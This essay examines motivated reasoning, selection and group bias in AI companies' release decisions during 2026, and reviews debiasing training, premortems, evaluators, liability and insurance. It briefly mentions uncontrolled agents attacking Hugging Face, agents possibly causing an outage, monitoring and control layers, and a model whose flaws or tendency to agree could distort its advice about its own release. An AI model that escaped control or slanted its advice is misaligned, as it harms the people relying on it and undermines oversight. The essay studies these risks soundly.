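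Motivated reasoning and selection are hard to tell from sincere disagreement. A motivated reasoner believes what she says, so a test of her honesty won't detect the bias. If well-paid employees think AI is safer than outsiders do, their pay may have shaped their opinion, their opinion may have led them to take the job, or they may know more about the models. A company could learn more by recording each employee's estimate of the risk on arrival and every year afterwards. A gap with outsiders on the first day would suggest selection, while one that appeared after employees received shares would suggest motivated reasoning, unless they had also learned something reassuring.

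### The release of Astra

In September 2026 people accused one another of every kind of error and self-interest described so far. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that as models become more capable, it gets harder to understand exactly what they can do. According to a Reuters account in the Cyprus Mail, such concerns were not enough to delay the release.

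OpenAI saw the release as careful. Its *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model the company's "most aligned", meaning the best at understanding and doing what users want, and describes a launch that began with a limited set of organisations and reached paying users over the following days. OpenAI had also paused some training in August and limited access to Astra's riskiest hacking abilities, so it had not simply rushed ahead.

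A company can release a model while warning that it is hard to understand without contradicting itself. It may be less sure what the new model will do but still think it safer than the one customers already have. The company should still take that uncertainty into account, because a small chance of much greater harm can raise the expected harm enough to make waiting the better choice.

OpenAI didn't publish a probability of catastrophe for Astra, so outsiders can't check whether the release followed from its own estimate. They also can't tell whether OpenAI would have waited without competition from Anthropic, whose Fable 5.1 still led one index of model intelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. The public record shows that OpenAI had a strong incentive to release and accepted some delay, but not whether bias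 affected the decision.

### The calls to slow down

Coxon resigned from Anthropic five days after the release. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he didn't call it fake. He also objected to private companies making such a decision alone. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he said that many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had but raced anyway because they expected someone less careful to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble". In effect, he accused many at OpenAI of misjudging the danger, and Anthropic of deliberately taking a risk it had no right to take.

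When Hubinger backed Coxon, he said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which means making it reliably do what people intend. Whether he is consistent in staying at Anthropic depends on how the company affects the risk of extinction. If the risk is 10% with Anthropic in the race and would be 12% without it, because less careful companies would take the lead, he has good reason to stay. If it would be 9% without Anthropic, he should want the company to stop. He gave only an overall figure for the risk, so nobody can check whether staying is consistent with his beliefs.

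On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, arguing that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what uncontrolled agents might do. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic would let in outside evaluators immediately, but he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits together, and governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

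Several rivals supported him, though in different terms. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Altman saw no need to wait for a law or an exemption from antitrust rules, which restrict agreements between competitors. Nadella warned against leaving AI in the hands of a few organisations. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this does not endorse any particular policy.

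Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI saw themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, with neither willing to slow down unless the other did. If that was why they raced, a credible offer from a rival to slow down should have changed their behaviour. By the end of November, OpenAI had held back a model and Anthropic had postponed a training run. Both steps fit this explanation but don't prove it, because each company also had problems of its own to fix.

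### The charge of commercial interest

Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He adds in a companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale.

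The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that only rich companies could afford the independent testing Amodei wants, and that restrictions on open models would drive out smaller competitors. *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, also urged suspicion of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that other sceptics see talk of danger as advertising meant to make products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied this, saying that executives who sound measured in public express fear in private.

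Investors' reactions don't show what Amodei wanted, because share prices reflect investors' expectations. AI shares fell in the week of his essay, which suggests that investors expected a slowdown to cost the industry money. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's own shares rose about 8% on 30 November, when it announced its training delay and 14-day wait.

He could answer Karpf that he believes Anthropic can best raise standards across the industry by leading it, and that leading takes money. This may be true, but it is also what a motivated reasoner in his position would be likely to believe. Still, a proposal can be right even if it benefits Anthropic. *'I told you so' will be too late*, a Financial Times column in The Irish Times, lists selfish motives the companies might have, including escaping a costly race, forming a cartel and heading off outside regulation. It supports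 a slowdown anyway, because the risks may be huge and hard to contain.

### Whether the alarm spread through the group

People may also have become afraid because others were. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call this an availability cascade. Each person who voices a fear makes it seem more plausible and makes it harder for others to disagree. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and within a week the heads of several rival companies were calling for restraint. Their agreement would be strong evidence if each had reached that view independently, but it would count for little more than one opinion if the others were following the first.

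Some of the concern predates Coxon's posts. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* describes a letter about pacing AI development that 1,224 employees of frontier companies had signed. OpenAI had paused training in August, and Altman said pacing had been a main topic there for weeks. But a cascade can also begin inside companies whose employees know one another, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many people judged the evidence for themselves.

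The timing of Amodei's essay is ambiguous too. Both of his reasons came from events over the summer, yet he published four days after Coxon resigned. He may have been waiting for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, published in late August, or Coxon may have influenced the timing of the essay but not his views. Others can at least check his forecast that agents may be able to take over the internet within a year. If AI systems are still far from this capability in September 2027, even though development hasn't slowed, he will have overestimated the danger.

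### Zuckerberg and liability

On 15 September, Zuckerberg argued against a coordinated slowdown. He said that users won't want agents that ignore their instructions and that companies face "significant" liability for harm, so each company has good reason to go at a safe pace. According to Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, his example was Meta's Muse model, which the company had delayed for several months to improve its safety and security without asking anyone else to wait. He also supported independent evaluators and said that Meta was putting most of its computing power into products for users rather than self-improving AI.

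If Zuckerberg's account is right, the Muse delay shows that a company can slow down without a deal with its rivals. Liability can also be expensive. Weeks earlier, Meta had agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. But even $18 billion is only 0.36% of the cost of the disaster in the worked example, far too little to make the company in that example wait. Zuckerberg's argument therefore works only for harms that a company can afford to compensate, which excludes a catastrophe.

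That gap doesn't make him biased, because he may think a catastrophe is too unlikely to matter, and he gave no probability. He also has an interest in the dispute. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thinks other companies will struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, and limits designed by those two could make it even harder for Meta.

### Trump and the White House accord

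President Trump argued against a slowdown in posts quoted in Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'*. He wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, that the United States was far ahead, and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres. He also wrote "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" and expected AI to bring more growth than oil or the internet.

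The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that Trump had spent millions of dollars on shares in companies pursuing AI, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. As with Amodei, this is a reason to check his argument, but it doesn't refute it.

Trump's "hoax" remark suggests he thinks the chance of catastrophe is close to zero. If so, his choice follows from that belief, and the disagreement is about the danger. His argument about China is weaker, because the further ahead the United States is, the less it risks by slowing down briefly. Global Times, a state-run Chinese newspaper, also attacked Amodei's proposal, calling it an attempt to preserve American dominance. That is an odd response if China simply stood to gain from the proposal, though state media may not reveal what the government wants. Even without competition from China, Trump's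 hopes for economic growth would count against delay. His golden goose image presents a slowdown as the loss of something the country already owns, and prospect theory predicts that this makes delay feel worse. To tell whether the wording affects his own choice, we would need to see how he responds to a differently worded proposal.

On 29 September, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House accord. Mascellino lists four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord doesn't limit the speed of development, and Trump still opposed a limit. Business Standard's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that earlier that day he had promised never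 to "stifle the growth" of the technology. Amodei also signed, but said there was still discussion about how to address the risks.

In WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, said the accord was meant to balance regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, argued that only liability, regulation and changing the race itself would work, because the American people suffer the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions.

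The new board committees could apply the five checks better than any outsider, because they can ask for internal estimates and dated memos. But the reports they receive under the accord cover whether the controls work. A committee could read all of them without learning what chance of disaster the chief executive had accepted, or whether she would have waited if her rivals had done so.

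## Reducing bias with training, structured methods and outside challenge

A board that thinks its chief executive underrates the danger of a model can train her, make her follow a structured method or bring in someone to challenge her. Psychologists have tested versions of all three, mostly on students and over a few weeks or months. Some reduce bias, but none can make a company care about losses that fall on other people.

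### Training people to notice bias

Early training programmes helped people with problems like the ones they had studied, but the benefit often did not carry over to unfamiliar problems unless the training was as extensive as a statistics course. An American intelligence research agency later funded a new attempt. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) had people in Pittsburgh either watch a 30-minute video about biases or play a computer game for about an hour. In one game, players search for a missing neighbour and have to judge people and theories on limited evidence. After each level, they learn how biased their judgments were and how to avoid the errors, then work through practice problems.

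The first experiment covered three biases, including the fundamental attribution error and confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and trusting evidence for what one already believes. The second covered three others, including anchoring, in which the first number a person sees influences their later estimates. The researchers tested people before the training, right after it, and again 8 weeks later in the first experiment and 12 weeks later in the second.

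| Training | Fall in measured bias straight afterwards | Fall after 8 or 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 46% | 35% |
| Video, first experiment | 19% | 20% |
| Game, second experiment | 32% | 24% |
| Video, second experiment | 26% | 19% |

These are large effects for an hour's work, but everyone in the experiments received some training, and people tend to do better on a test when they retake it. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes a later study in which some people watched a video unrelated to bias. Eight weeks later, they too were less biased than before, though they had improved less than people who had played the games. The percentages in the table therefore probably overstate what the training achieved.

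In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman tested a much shorter intervention on the NATO officials. Before the survey, 689 officials chosen at random spent an average of two minutes reading a text explaining that earlier groups had been overconfident and that nearly everyone would have scored better by being less certain. Their Brier scores averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who had not read it. That is a worthwhile gain for two minutes, but answering 50% to every question would have produced a better score of 0.25. Each official took the survey only once, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted even a day.

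About nine-tenths of the improvement came from officials giving less extreme answers. Their average distance from 50% fell from 28 percentage points to 23, or by about 18%. Moving toward 50% improves the estimates of overconfident people but worsens those of people who aren't overconfident. If a safety team made the same proportional correction to a sound estimate of 1 in 1,000, the estimate would rise to about 9%, high enough to stop a release. A company should therefore find out how its staff err before it tries to correct them. Friedman's survey and individual feedback took only about twenty minutes for each group of officials.

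Training can also improve real forecasts. In the Good Judgment Project, thousands of volunteers predicted world events in tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that less than an hour of training consistently improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over four years of tournaments, compared with an untrained group. Friedman's briefing produced a gain of about 6%. The project's organisers also picked out the best forecasters, put people in teams and combined their forecasts mathematically, so training explains only part of the project's success.

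### Whether training changes decisions

People can learn to answer questions about bias and still make the same decisions at work. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether training changed the behaviour of graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school. The students signed up to play the missing-neighbour game. In an ordinary class, they solved a business case modelled on the Challenger launch, without being told that the two were connected. Because of the timetable, some had played the game before they solved the case and others had not yet played it.

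Each student ran a motor racing team and had to decide whether to race or withdraw, and withdrawing carried a large, certain cost. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed and looked inconclusive. Another showed the races without failures. Only students who compared the two could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold. Of the 108 untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 trained students.

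Sources disagree about how to state this result. The paper's original abstract says that training made students 29% less likely to choose the worse option, but its own figures give a different answer:

(72.2 − 58.8) ÷ 72.2 = 18.6%

The journal's current abstract for *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* correctly gives 19% as the relative reduction in students who chose to race, which was the wrong choice. That is a drop of 13.4 percentage points. Korteling and colleagues misread the 19% as the share of students who benefited from training and call that share low. Most of the trained students still chose to race.

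Students picked their own training sessions, so the study was not a randomised experiment. The trained students scored higher on a short test of careful thinking, either because more careful people signed up for the early sessions or because the game had made them more careful. Two checks make the first explanation less likely. Trained students were still less likely to race after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for that test, grades, gender, work experience and English. The same was true among the 94 students who played the game within three days before or after the case, and who were therefore probably more alike. Of these, 48.0% of the trained students raced, compared with 72.7% of the untrained.

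It is less clear how long the effect lasts. Of the students who had trained up to 11 days before the case, 56.8% raced, compared with 63.2% of the 57 who had trained 43 to 52 days before it. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between these groups and take this as a sign that the effect had not faded. But 63.2% isn't significantly different from the untrained students' 72.2% either. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large almost a quarter of the time.

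Of the people trained in these studies, national risk analysts do the work closest to estimating the danger of AI. They advise a government on threats like pandemics, floods and nuclear accidents. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested a 40-minute training, which included the racing case as a group exercise, on 118 master's students and 71 analysts, more than half of all those in one European country. Confirmation bias fell in both groups. The analysts started out less biased than the students, even on questions unrelated to their work, but after the training they still gave biased answers more than a third of the time. The researchers retested people immediately and had no untrained group, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

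Longer courses may reduce bias more. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop et al., 2026) compared students who spent a semester learning rules of good reasoning, and how to recognise when each applies, with students in other philosophy classes. Where the training worked, it reduced biases by more than 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect, for up to 16 months. It did not reduce the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely. Staff who write risk reports for a chief executive could take such a course, even though the executive is unlikely to.

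Taken together, the studies support more modest expectations. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covered 54 randomised trials with nearly 11,000 students. The average effect was 0.26 standard deviations, so a typical trained student would do better than about 60% of untrained ones. The true effect may be smaller, because every trial's methods carried an unclear or high risk of error and some studies with disappointing results appear to have gone unpublished.

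Korteling and colleagues looked for studies that retested people at least two weeks after training or tested their real behaviour in a new setting. They found only 12, and only the Paris study met the second condition. They concluded that there is too little evidence that training helps people much in real life. They also suspect that some trainees learn a trick for one kind of problem, such as looking for evidence against a theory whenever somebody gives them a theory to test.

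Most of the 12 studies also covered the same six biases, which intelligence agencies had chosen as relevant to their analysts. Sunk costs, framing and overconfidence matter at least as much to a company deciding whether to release a model. Each appeared in only one of the 17 experiments in the review, and the study that covered them found no lasting reduction in any of them.

### Arguing against oneself

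A structured method gives people steps to follow when they make a decision, so they don't need to remember a course they took months earlier. The simplest is to consider the opposite. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty studies on whether it deters murder. People usually find fault with studies that contradict their views and accept those that support them. Asking participants whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result reduced this bias, but asking them to be fair and unbiased didn't.

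The method has also worked against motivated reasoning. In a 1997 experiment that reused the Texas lawsuit over the injured motorcyclist, Babcock, Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff had some of the students read about self-serving bias and list the weaknesses in their own case before they bargained. The two sides' guesses about the judge's award differed by about $4,700, compared with about $21,800 for students who hadn't done this, and 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35%. In another experiment, reading about the bias without listing weaknesses made no difference, perhaps because people assumed that the bias affected only their opponents.

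An executive could do the same by writing down the best reasons to delay a launch before she reads the safety report. An official who wants to block a model could list the best reasons to allow it. Both lists should be short. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to think of ways a historical war could have ended differently. Those who had to think of ten were more convinced afterwards that the real outcome had been likely than those who had to think of two. They seem to have found it hard to come up with ten and concluded that there weren't many alternatives.

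### Premortems

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down why. The members then read out their reasons and use them to revise the plan. The psychologist Gary Klein, who devised the method, argues that it lets people voice doubts without seeming disloyal. Before launching a model, an AI company might ask its staff to imagine that a year has passed and the model has caused a disaster.

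There is less evidence for premortems than their popularity suggests. Klein cites a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, in which people gave more reasons for an event when they imagined it had definitely happened, though more reasons aren't necessarily better ones. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 people to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons.

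Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and the experiment couldn't show whether they were. A vivid account of a disaster can also make the disaster seem more likely than it is. A company could guard against this with a second exercise, in which staff imagine that it delayed the launch for a year and that the delay was a serious mistake.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

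Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed the analysis of competing hypotheses to stop intelligence analysts from settling too early on one explanation. Analysts list every plausible hypothesis across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. They mark whether each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, and disregard any evidence that fits them all. They then favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it.

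After the outage at OpenAI in July 2026, for example, staff could have compared two explanations, an equipment fault and actions by the agents, and looked for facts that either one failed to account for. However, the method works only on the evidence that analysts have, and the people in charge had not understood what their colleagues saw in May.

Intelligence agencies taught the method for years with hardly any tests of whether it worked. In 2008, Paul Lehner and colleagues found in an experiment that it reduced confirmation bias only among people with no experience of intelligence work. In 2018, David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared 50 analysts from the same intake, some of whom had just learned the method. Those who used it were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate.

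A mechanical correction worked much better. The analysts' probabilities for a set of competing hypotheses often failed to add up to 100%. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to total 100% and then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61%. An AI company could do this with the estimates its staff already give, without changing how they think.

Methods like these are also least common among the people who make the biggest decisions. Friedman notes that junior intelligence analysts use structured techniques widely, but that it would be highly unusual for the most senior officials to work through one. A safety team may apply these methods correctly and then pass its report to an executive who decides by instinct.

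### Whether groups correct their members

Important decisions about AI usually go through a committee, on the theory that members will catch one another's mistakes. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) tested this theory in three large experiments on biases that push people towards conflict: reactive devaluation, gambling to avoid a loss, and the tendency to assume that harm was deliberate.

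Groups were just as biased as individuals. Whether a leader decided or the members had an equal say made no significant difference. Diverse groups were about as biased as groups of similar people, and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Kertzer told the Harvard Gazette (*Would Russia have invaded if it wasn’t just one man making call?*) that people's willingness to take risks when they are losing may even grow in a group. So a head of government who is tempted by a crash programme because she fears losing the lead in AI can't count on her cabinet to restrain her.

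This is partly because averaging preserves an error that everyone shares. It cancels errors that point in different directions, which is why it helped the intelligence analysts. But if ten executives all believe the danger is half what it is, their average estimate will also be half the true level. Groups are more useful when their members hold different information, as on a committee where only one person has read the test results. The experiments in *Hawkish Biases* did not cover that case, because they concerned shared biases rather than the pooling of evidence.

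### Devil's advocates, real dissenters and accountability

Some boards appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the plan whatever they think of it. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared devil's advocates with people who sincerely disagreed. Groups with a sincere dissenter thought more widely and came up with better ideas. When a devil's advocate made the same arguments, people spent more effort thinking of reasons to support their original view.

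In a 2002 study by Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey, about 200 employees and managers discussed an investment in groups. Groups whose members all agreed asked mainly for information that supported their choice. A devil's advocate reduced this bias somewhat, but real disagreement reduced it more. A company that wants a serious argument about a launch should therefore include someone in the discussion who thinks the launch is a bad idea, which is harder if its most worried employees have resigned.

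Making people explain themselves can also help, depending on how it is done. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully if they know in advance that they will have to justify their reasoning to an audience whose opinion they don't know. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it. If they learn only afterwards that they must explain themselves, they defend whatever they have done. For example, a chief executive whose board has already promised investors a spring launch knows what the board wants to hear, so having to justify her decision to the board may not make her think more carefully.

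Accountability can also make people too cautious. In 1994 Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people whether to allow a drug that would save some patients and kill others. Those who expected to justify their answer were less willing to let a new drug onto the market, and more inclined to delay the decision or pass it to someone else. An official who must answer publicly for any harm from releasing a new AI model, but never for harm from withholding it, is in much the same position.

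### Evaluators inside AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. These evaluators would see test results before the company had decided how to interpret them, and they would not own shares that gain from a launch. They could find mistakes that the company overlooked in a safety argument, as METR and Redwood Research did when they reviewed OpenAI's monitoring.

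Whether evaluators report what they find may depend on who hires them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For some of the factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they visited went on to pollute less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. But it suggests that evaluators will be less frank if an AI company selects and pays them than if their pay comes from a common fund.

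Evaluators who share an office with a company's team for years may also come to see its habits as normal. Partly for this reason, American nuclear regulators limit how long each of the inspectors they station at every power plant can stay. Yet inspectors worked at the Davis-Besse plant throughout the years when acid was eating into its reactor. Evaluators can also be too cautious, because people who fear AI may be more likely to want to become evaluators, and nobody blames an evaluator for the benefits lost when a model isn't released.

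### Asking an AI for a second opinion

In 2024 Philipp Schoenegger, Peter Park, Ezra Karger and colleagues tested AI-assisted forecasting on 991 people. Some could consult an assistant built on a leading model of the time and told to reason like an expert forecaster. Others had the same model, told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. A comparison group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Both versions of the stronger assistant improved accuracy by roughly a quarter.

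Since the badly instructed assistant helped about as much as the well-instructed one, the benefit probably came more from information and discussion than from correcting people's biases. Models are now far more capable, and could search a long safety report for contradictions or list objections that a committee had missed. But if a company asks a model whether to release that same model, a flaw that makes the model dangerous could also distort its advice. A model that tends to agree with its user might also give an executive better arguments for what she already wants to do.

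### What a corrected estimate can't change

These remedies all aim to improve judgment. Suppose that, in the worked example, training or a frank evaluator persuades an executive that the chance of disaster from an immediate release is 1 in 1,000, when she had believed it was 1 in 2,000. The effect on her decision depends on whose losses she counts.

| | Believes the danger is 1 in 2,000 | Believes the danger is 1 in 1,000 |
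|---|---|---|
| Counts society's loss of $5 trillion | Releases now | Waits three months |
| Counts only the company's loss of $50 billion | Releases now | Releases now |

An executive in the top row makes a better choice, and society gains $1.75 billion. In the bottom row nothing changes. Testing removes three-quarters of the danger, so on the company's own books waiting pays only if:

0.75 × chance of disaster × $50 billion > $2 billion

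The company would prefer to wait only if the chance of harm were above 5.3%, more than fifty times the true figure of 1 in 1,000, so accurate information about the danger will not change its decision. At 5.3%, the company would be indifferent between waiting and releasing at once, even though releasing at once would carry an expected loss to society of about $267 billion.

Changing the incentive without correcting the estimate can also fail. If the law somehow made the company bear the entire $5 trillion loss, but its executive still believed the danger was 1 in 2,000, she would release at once. In this example, the company waits only if it both bears the loss and estimates the danger correctly.

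### Liability and insurance

Liability can't make a company fear a loss larger than it can pay, a problem lawyers describe by calling the company "judgment-proof". Courts could get round this by charging companies for near misses, while they are still solvent. If releasing a model now imposes an expected loss of $5 billion on society, and the company could pay at most $50 billion for a near miss, at least one release in ten would have to lead to a near miss for the expected charges to match that loss. Near misses would need to be a hundred times as common as disasters, and courts would have to recognise them reliably.

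Penalties can also increase the behaviour they are meant to discourage. Morewedge and colleagues describe Israeli day-care centres that began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, because they treated the fine as the price of extra care. An AI company could likewise treat a fine for skipping tests as a cost of launching on time. Morewedge and colleagues add that higher stakes can make a bias worse if people don't know how biased they are, since they may try harder with the wrong method.

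Insurance could change both what a company gains from taking a risk and how large it thinks the risk is. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes how insurers can make clients safer by charging risky ones more, leaving each to pay part of any loss, inspecting their work, refusing cover until they meet a standard, and paying for safety research. An insurer that quotes a price also has to estimate the danger with its own money at stake. If the price were twice what an executive's own figures implied, she would learn that someone without her attachment to the product thought it twice as dangerous.

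Insurance can create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the damage. It improves safety only if the insurer's precautions outweigh this effect, and its record is mixed. Some insurers have spread good practice through whole industries. Others have underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information.

Suppose an insurer covers the company in the worked example for $500 billion. Three months of testing would cut the insurer's expected payout from $500 million to $125 million, so it could offer a $375 million discount for waiting. But waiting costs the company $2 billion, so the company would pay the higher premium and release now. If premiums matched the expected payout, the cover would have to be about $2.7 trillion for the discount to make waiting worthwhile. But insurers often charge several times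 the expected payout for rare disasters whose odds they can't measure. If this insurer charged six times the expected payout, the discount would be $2.25 billion, and the company would wait.

In the article, Cristian Trout proposes that governments require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer that the developers own together. The owners would pay for one another's disasters, so each would have a reason to watch the rest. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned, because it would be insuring itself. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the research. He bases his case on economic theory and the history of other industries, and nobody has tried the scheme on AI catastrophes. An insurer owned by AI companies might also share their optimism.

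### Testing remedies on real releases

No published experiment appears to test any of these remedies on a real decision to release an AI model. The nearest evidence comes from business students who did an exercise about an imaginary racing team and risk analysts who filled in questionnaires. OpenAI tightened its monitoring and let in outside evaluators after July 2026, but without a comparison group, nobody can say how much either step improved its later decisions.

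A trial that studied only release decisions would take too long. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Paris, researchers would need almost 400 decisions. If six companies each released a model every 13 weeks, that would take about 16 years, and both the models and the companies would have changed greatly by then.

Companies make smaller safety decisions every day, however, and they could experiment on those. A company could send a random half of its monitoring alerts to staff who must write down one innocent and one dangerous explanation before closing each case. It could also plant flaws in some safety reports and count both the flaws reviewers miss and the sound reports they object to, because counting only missed flaws would favour reviewers who object to everything.
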